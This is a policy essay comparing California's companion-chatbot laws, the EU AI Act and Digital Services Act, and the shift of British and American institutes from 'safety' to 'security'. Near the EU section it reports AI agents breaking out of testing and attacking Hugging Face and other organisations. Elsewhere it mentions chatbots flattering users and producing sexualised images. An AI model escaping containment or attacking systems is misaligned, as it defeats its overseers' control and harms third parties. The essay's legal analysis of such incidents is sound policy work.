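The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any "operator" that offers a companion chatbot platform to someone in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and simple voice assistants.

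An operator must tell users of any age that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. It must have and publish a suicide protocol, and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must provide reminders to take breaks and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made.

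These duties are modest. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, but the final law does neither. The rules for minors are also weakened because they apply only to users the operator knows are minors, and an operator that never asks about age will know of few.

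New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, with safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first such law with protections specifically for minors. The two states also define companion chatbots differently. New York's definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. A company could leave the law's scope by stopping its chatbot from asking such questions. That might be a good result, since unprompted questions can keep a lonely person talking. But the chatbot could then also be exempt from the suicide safeguards, even if suicidal users still talk to it.

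Which products a safety law covers depends partly on its definitions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

### A stricter bill, and the veto

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), in October 2025. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating; offering unsupervised therapy; engaging in sexual conversation; and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

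The test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, even if it had never done it. Companies' own thresholds for catastrophic risk work in a similar way. This test is very demanding for a system that can produce almost any sentence. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a general-purpose chatbot could comply only by banning everyone under 18. Its members gave the example of healthy eating tips, which are useful to most people but might encourage disordered eating in a user whose eating disorder the chatbot doesn't know about. They also thought that some answers should respect a child's beliefs, such as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa.

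Newsom accepted much of this. He called the harms "abhorrent" but wrote that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban, and that adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely. Supporters, including the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, had replied to the industry that deaths like Adam Raine's followed from companies' design choices. They said that features that encourage attachment regularly appear in chatbots not marketed as companions.

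The veto resembles Newsom's veto of SB 1047 the year before. Each bill would have kept a product from some or all of the public until the company could show that a danger was absent or small enough. Newsom instead signed laws that mostly require companies to have procedures.

### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on another bill. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first proposed a ballot measure together, but dropped it after child safety groups and others objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. The legislature then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

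The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is far more detailed than SB 243. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. If the operator admits children, its default settings must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change the defaults.

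The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things to a child user. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The operator may not sell personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot, though this rule does not protect adults' information. Had the rule been in force, it might have kept the information of Character.AI's 2.1 million minors out of the auction, but a court would have had to decide whether it covered a bankruptcy sale.

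Large operators will need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032, which partly addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network about costs for start-ups.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If one negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be

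100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a company could face a far larger penalty for a badly designed chatbot for teenagers than for ignoring its own plan to prevent a bioweapon attack.

Families have weaker legal remedies under the new Adam's Law than under SB 243. SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, but a child who sues under Adam's Law can recover only actual damages. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Families also cannot sue under Adam's Law over a skipped risk assessment or the sale of a child's data.

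The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when companion chatbot law would not require break reminders for minors, though operators would still need a suicide protocol. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, probably from 1 January, when California laws usually take effect, but its new rules on time limits and chatbot behaviour don't start until 1 July.

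### What lawmakers carried over from social media

Many of the provisions in Adam's Law have a precedent in rules for social media, as the table shows.

| Measure | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Under a 2024 California law, platforms must from 2027 treat users as minors unless they reasonably determine otherwise | Adam's Law makes operators determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child |
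| Parental controls | The 2024 law requires a parent's consent before a minor gets an "addictive feed" | Only a parent can relax the limits on time, memory and notifications |
| Limits on addictive design | A 2026 California law bars infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 | One hour per session, two hours a day, no push notifications by default |
| Duty of care | Proposed in federal child-safety bills | In a draft of Adam's Law, but not in the final version |
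| Suits by attorneys general | States' cases against Meta, which led to an $18 billion settlement | Eight states' cases against OpenAI |

Lawmakers and officials have also applied to AI the idea of a "dark pattern", a design that undermines a user's ability to choose freely, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription. In a letter to AI developers that the Assembly committee quotes, 42 attorneys general argued that flattering and delusional answers are dark patterns. This extends the term well beyond features that regulators can inspect, such as a hidden button, because whether a compliment is manipulative depends on who receives it and what that person has just said.

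This approach had its largest success in the summer of 2026, when Meta agreed in a settlement to pay $18 billion, change its platforms and strengthen its safeguards. Meta then urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt some of the same standards. The Associated Press asked child-safety advocates and researchers what the settlement meant for AI. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the main lesson advocates drew was to act sooner. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but did not introduce accounts for teenagers until 2024. OpenAI took about four years to introduce them for ChatGPT.

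Experts told the AP that the protections in the settlement cannot easily apply to AI, because young people use it differently. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that a chatbot can tutor a student or help with homework, so a limit of two hours a day, which California adopted, is harder to justify than it would be for social media.

Kristin Bride, who has campaigned for social media reform since her teenage son's death, said the settlement dealt with dangers that people had known about for years. She asked, "How are we going to get at what we don't know is coming?" A settlement can't address unknown dangers because it depends on harm that has already happened. The risk assessments that Adam's Law requires might find them if operators look for new dangers instead of testing only for familiar ones.

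### Whom these rules reach

Privacy and chatbot laws cover many more companies than SB 53 does. A three-person start-up that rents a model from OpenAI and gives it a friendly character is an operator under SB 243 but would not be covered by SB 53. The start-up decides how the character behaves and whether children can use it, so it makes sense to put duties on the start-up. But if the model learned to flatter users during training, the start-up may be unable to correct that, and only the developer could fix it for every product built on the model.

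The duties depend on who uses a product and what they use it for. The same model might need a suicide protocol as a companion chatbot but not as a parcel-tracking assistant. Harm to one person is enough for a lawsuit, and for most of these laws' history, legal action has come only after someone was harmed. But Adam's Law requires companies to take some precautions before release, as the catastrophic-risk laws do.

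Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can give expert help with a nerve agent, and only its own staff use it. SB 243 does not apply to a bot used only for internal research, and Adam's Law expressly excludes a company when it makes a chatbot available only to employees at work. Even if these laws applied, time limits, parental controls and crisis referrals would be irrelevant to the nerve-agent risk, as would the EU's new ban on apps that make fake nude images.

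Data protection law comes closest to covering this laboratory, because it can apply to training before a product has any users. But the legal question is whether the laboratory was entitled to use the data. A model trained entirely on lawfully obtained documents containing no personal information could be extremely dangerous without raising a privacy problem.

General law can still apply. In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Attorney General's Office relied on public nuisance and unfair competition, not on any law about chatbots or privacy. People who think AI safety is mainly about users can accept this gap as a result of keeping a law focused. The gap is harder to accept for those who say that chatbot and privacy laws make a separate law on catastrophic risk unnecessary.

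### Did these measures fail on social media?

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that many of the bills reuse measures that did not work for social media. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, mandatory time limits and outright bans, among other measures. Ambrose also rejects the "addiction" narrative and thinks lawmakers are scapegoating sycophancy.

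Ambrose supports some regulation. The report says that child suicides and other recent cases establish a clear need for effective rules. It recommends better parental controls, safeguards for conversations about suicide, more research, and clear definitions that exempt harmless products. Adam's Law already includes much of this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a broader *duty of care*, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and run a chatbot. They would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards. It cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites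 leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to bring them back. Companies that earn money from attention have a reason to build such features, and a company that is alone in not building them risks losing business to its competitors.

A duty of care is more flexible than a list of banned behaviours. The legislators who wrote Adam's Law could forbid a chatbot to simulate romance because they had heard of chatbots doing so. Under a general duty, a company would also be responsible for a foreseeable harm that nobody had listed. But a company cannot easily tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable, so a cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing eating or sadness with teenagers at all.

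California came close to adopting such a duty. Drafts published by CalMatters show that one version of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The final law keeps the risk assessment and the audits but not that general duty. The standard was very similar to the one in SB 1047, and it was also dropped from New York's RAISE Act. Legislators on both sides of the safety debate have found it much easier to require companies to assess risks than to prohibit them from creating those risks.

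ITIF is right that lawmakers should adapt social media rules before applying them to chatbots, and its objection to time limits is strong. The Pew Research Center found that American teenagers mostly use chatbots to look up information and get help with schoolwork, while about 12% have sought emotional support or advice from them. California's limit counts two hours spent on an essay the same as two hours spent discussing suicide. Parents can lift the limit, but the children most at risk may be those whose parents are least attentive.

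The broader claim that the social media measures failed is less convincing. Platforms adopted many of them late, and some California rules do not apply fully until 2027. Researchers also disagree about how much harm social media causes, so it is hard to tell whether any measure has reduced it. It would be fairer to call the measures untested. Flattery is also more than a scapegoat, since experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that it made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

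ITIF's proposals and the duty of care barely address adults' chats. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) calls for a comprehensive data privacy law and large penalties for harming children, so that companies gain less from keeping users talking. Such a privacy law would protect adults as well as teenagers without requiring anyone to prove their age.

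### Age checks, free speech and privacy

A company can't treat children differently without sorting them from adults, and that means checking everyone. Suppose Character.AI had run age-estimation software on its 21 million American accounts, of which about 2.1 million belonged to registered minors, and that the software was wrong about 5% of the people in each group. It would have classed

0.05 × 18.9 million = 945,000

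adults as children and missed 105,000 children. About a third of the accounts that it labelled as children's would have belonged to adults. Those adults would then have had to accept a child's restrictions or prove their age, perhaps by uploading an identity document to a company that later tried to auction its users' data.

Ambrose suggests a "child flag" instead. A parent would flag a device as a child's when setting it up, and apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Nobody else would need to prove anything. The drawback is that a child is protected only if a parent sets the flag.

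California has taken a middle approach. Under its Digital Age Assurance Act, an app requests a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, so a chatbot company can learn that someone is under 18 without seeing a document. Adam's Law requires operators to use this system first. If the system provides no age bracket, they must use the age test in the 2024 law on addictive feeds. An operator can avoid age checks by treating all its users as children, but few adults would accept a two-hour limit and a chatbot that doesn't remember them, so most companies will probably check ages.

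Child safety can also conflict with privacy after the age check. An operator needs a system that monitors what children write to detect a threat of suicide. Adam's Law also requires operators, in some cases, to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years so that families and courts can see them. The Raines' case depends on records like these. A privacy regulator would normally want a company to collect as little as possible about a child's mental health and delete it soon.

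The free-speech objection to such laws is that they restrict what people may read as well as what companies may publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made this argument against California's social media law, warning that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The argument could apply to chatbots too. For example, a gay teenager who can't talk to his parents might want to ask a chatbot about his feelings without their permission. Adam's Law partly addresses this problem by not requiring operators to alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

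American courts have blocked some AI laws on free-speech grounds. Curl and Rozenshtein point to rulings against election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, where judges feared that broad wording would discourage parody and satire. A ban on push notifications is fairly safe from such challenges because it does not depend on what a message says. The ban on excessive praise is more vulnerable because a judge would have to read the chatbot's words and decide how much praise a child deserved.

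## How does European law combine the two ideas?

California has separate laws for catastrophic risk and companion chatbots, while the European Union addresses both kinds of concern in one statute, the AI Act of 2024. The EU also has an older law for online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Both laws require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The DSA uses the term for the effects of very large platforms on people's rights, elections, children and wellbeing, while the AI Act uses it for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

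The phrase "systemic risk" comes from banking, where it means the danger that one failure will cause others until the whole system stops working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the Digital Services Act captures this idea better than the newer AI Act.

### Two definitions

The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. Under Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must look every year for risks "stemming from the design or functioning" of its service or from how people use it. The article names four kinds:

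- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and "physical and mental well-being"

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" countermeasures, such as changing a recommender system or adding age checks. This requirement is very close to the platform-harm idea of safety.

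The AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into the many products that other companies build on it.

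Article 51 determines which models have systemic risk. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

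| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties? | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Where does the risk come from? | The design, functioning or use of a service | A model's advanced capabilities |
| How does harm spread? | From user to user | From a model into products built on it |
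| Who checks? | An independent auditor, every year | The Commission, which can test the model itself |

The word "specific" distinguishes the two meanings, which look more alike than they are because both laws mention fundamental rights. If "specific" meant that no weaker model could pose the same kind of risk, almost no risk would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader rule, but they conclude that a risk counts if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with weaker ones.

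Suppose an old model and a new one would each lead employers to reject 30,000 women unfairly in a year. The new model adds nothing to the risk, so on this reading the discrimination is not systemic. Now suppose the yearly chance that someone uses a model in an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000 with the old model and 1 in 1,000 with the new one. The expected number of deaths rises from 0.01 to 1 a year, so this risk could be systemic.

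This is a sensible way to decide what frontier developers should answer for, but it is poor at identifying which dangers are large. Hacker and colleagues would separate the two questions by having the law define systemic risk broadly, then state openly that only some developers have duties, for practical reasons such as sparing small companies. They also point out that a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if it is as dangerous as before.

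### How general-purpose models came into the Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it modelled the law on EU rules for products such as toys and lifts, whose makers must show that a product is safe before selling it. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and class others as high-risk, including choosing among job applicants, marking exams and helping the police. Developers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The proposal also aimed to protect rights, and Article 1 of the final Act still lists "health, safety, fundamental rights" among the things it protects.

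This scheme did not suit a model that one customer uses to screen job applicants and another uses to write software, because its developer has no single use to assess. EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made the subject urgent. In its June 2023 version of the law, the European Parliament added duties for developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

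Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet documentation and copyright rules, with some exceptions for open-source models, but only developers of models with systemic risk would have to manage that risk. A code of practice would supply the details. The Act therefore covers a hiring tool because of its purpose, even if it runs on a small model, and covers frontier models for any purpose because of their abilities.

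### What the Code of Practice requires

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the Code covers. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* says it was written for about 5 to 15 companies. It warns that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updates the threshold.

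Like the American state laws, the chapter requires a written safety framework, but it demands more of the framework's contents. A company must define levels of risk in advance, describe the protections that each level calls for, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. Before releasing a model, it must identify and analyse the systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment. In this respect the Code is closer to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, than to the state laws that followed. However, each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, so the Code's strictness depends largely on whether the Commission's AI Office challenges lenient standards. The lead drafters wanted the office's safety unit to have 100 staff.

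According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but they have considerable freedom to conclude that their models pose none.

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of risks. But the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed threats to fundamental rights separately, among risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the Code was narrowing the law they had agreed on.

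Hacker and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that are more likely now and affect many vulnerable people. Covering both equally would have made costs harder for companies to predict. Hacker and colleagues call the final version a compromise but see its omission of risks to rights as a significant gap.

The protesters were right that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate. The drafters could therefore defend their short list as faithful to the Act. Much of the fault lies with the definition, which is meant to protect rights but excludes many of the ways AI violates them.

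The Code's incident-reporting rules combine the two concerns more successfully. The European Commission's text sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
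| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

One death is enough to make an incident reportable in Europe, far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report a suicide to which its chatbot contributed. Yet it may never have assessed the risk of suicide beforehand, because suicide is not one of the four risks that companies must assess.

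### The delay for high-risk uses

Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

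Companies reasonably complained that they would have to meet requirements before anyone had explained how. But a woman unfairly rejected by hiring software now has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Data protection and equality law still apply to her, but she may first have to discover that something went wrong. The Act would have required the developer to look for the problem in advance.

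### The ban on nudification apps

The Digital Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The scandal behind it began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X first limited the image feature to paying customers and later said it would block such edits of real people. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA.

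The Commission could use the DSA because X is a very large platform and the systemic risks covered by the law include illegal content and gender-based violence. The AI Act's rules on frontier models were less useful. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the Code's safety chapter, but fake nudes are not among the four risks that signatories must assess. Hacker and colleagues note that image models far from the frontier can also make fake nudes, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most capable models.

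Lawmakers responded by adding nudification apps to the Act's list of banned practices, which applies to models of any size. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It is much clearer than a duty to assess threats to dignity, but it came eleven months after the scandal and will not help with new kinds of abuse that are not on the list.

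### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, while those for high-risk uses were still pending. It can test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that a company can also be fined for withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking a test. Large fines could have political consequences, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

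The Commission already had two cases to consider. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that officials were talking to both companies.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day. Five days later, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI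 Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The requests are not findings that either company broke the law. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

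### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both companies could argue that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who argued in the Euronews report that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, and that it was a stretch to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

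An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a stronger argument that the law *should* cover escapes than that it already does. Affecting a market is different from placing a product on it. The Act's definition of "putting into service" also refers to use for an "intended purpose", and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

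The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on how the companies managed risk. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Code, signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. If a company later sells the model, or was already selling it when the test happened, the Commission can ask what the company did about the dangers it had found. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts, and the Act might still not cover a model that a company never releases.

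If Scannell is right, the exemption leaves a gap at the stage where people worried about loss of control most want oversight. The exemption makes sense for products such as toys, which rarely harm the public before they are sold. California's SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to report on models they use internally.

### One law, two sets of rules

The Act brings the two concerns together in places. The Code's reporting deadlines cover both a single death and an attack on infrastructure. Manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, overlaps with the election risks that the DSA covers. The AI Office oversees frontier models and also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI built into very large platforms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) places threats to fundamental rights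 beside the Code's four risks, as though they had the same standing.

For the most part, however, the Act puts the two aims in one law without reconciling them. The rules for hiring software and the rules on bioweapons and loss of control apply under different conditions and impose largely different duties, so lawmakers could delay the first set by 16 months while the Commission started enforcing the second on time.

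The division causes trouble when a model is built into a platform, as Grok was into X. A recital to the AI Act suggests that a very large platform that manages its risks under the DSA should generally count as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties for a model built into its service, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but Hacker and colleagues argue that it works only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. Assessing either one alone could miss how the platform adds to the harm. When a model makes a fake nude for one user, it hurts one person, but a feed that then shows the picture to millions makes the injury far worse and may encourage others to copy it.

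Covering both ideas in one statute still has a practical advantage. Because the definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, the Commission could ask a frontier developer to justify its conclusion that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. California has no comparable power under SB 53. But discrimination was not among the three subjects Virkkunen gave for the first requests, which were security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

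## Why did governments replace "safety" with "security"?

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, and by June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models mainly for threats to national security. Both kept studying weapons and hacking but no longer listed bias and privacy, which had been part of the original plans, among their areas of work.

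### Bletchley and Biden's order

The British government invited about 100 people to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It suggested defining the term as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms, whether they affect one person or the whole world. This definition is about as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Yet the government focused the summit mainly on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to bodies such as the OECD and to each country's own lawmakers.

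More than 100 organisations and experts objected in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations among the signatories. They complained of speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while employers were already firing people by algorithm. The government could answer that other forums were dealing with such harms, but this would not address the letter's other complaint, that the people most affected by AI had hardly any say at the summit.

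Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed a much broader document, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The first of its eight principles, that AI must be "safe and secure", mentions biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Civil rights, consumer protection and privacy each have their own principle. The order also defines a class of powerful models that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, automate serious cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

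Biden's order therefore used "safe" mostly for the larger dangers and other words for the rest. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### The summits after Bletchley

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the emphasis on safety. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told attendees that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety" (MacCarthy, 2025, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*). India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in 2026. CSIS finds that these meetings had turned from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

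Neither camp got what it wanted from the Paris summit. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that it had "guillotined" the work on existential risk begun at Bletchley. People worried about discrimination might have preferred the summit's declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. But the United States and Britain, which had set up the two institutes, declined to sign it, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*.

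### What the institutes stopped doing

British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced his institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

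Those statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). One of its four testing priorities was "societal impacts", including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased answers and systemic discrimination. Both statements could be true only if the institute had done little work on these impacts in its first 15 months. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start, and MacCarthy describes its testing similarly. The renaming may therefore have ended plans for work on bias more than the work itself.

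In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department, such as a competition for technical solutions to discrimination, were dealing with bias. In July 2026 the government broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute, which tests frontier models, went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while responsibility for online safety and misinformation went to the department for culture and media.

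The United States made the change in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden back doors in rival countries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI has a conflict of interest, even if its tests are sound, because it tests American models while defending their makers abroad.

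The table compares the British institute's original plans with the two bodies' tasks when they were renamed.

| | UK institute, November 2023 | UK institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime in general | Yes, with a new team for criminal misuse | Not on the list |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Not on the list |
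| Privacy | Yes | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Manipulation | Yes | Not on the list | Only foreign influence through rivals' AI |
| Loss of control | Yes | In Kyle's letter, but not in the press release | Not on the list |
| Rival countries' AI | Not on the list | Tests of models from anywhere | Yes |

Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the old institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Later events mostly support MacKenzie on testing. CAISI published an evaluation of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five large American developers. But Carvao was right that the priorities had changed. Albergotti had found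 that the old institute's responsibilities included privacy and workforce skills, and neither is among CAISI's listed tasks.

### Security as a third framing

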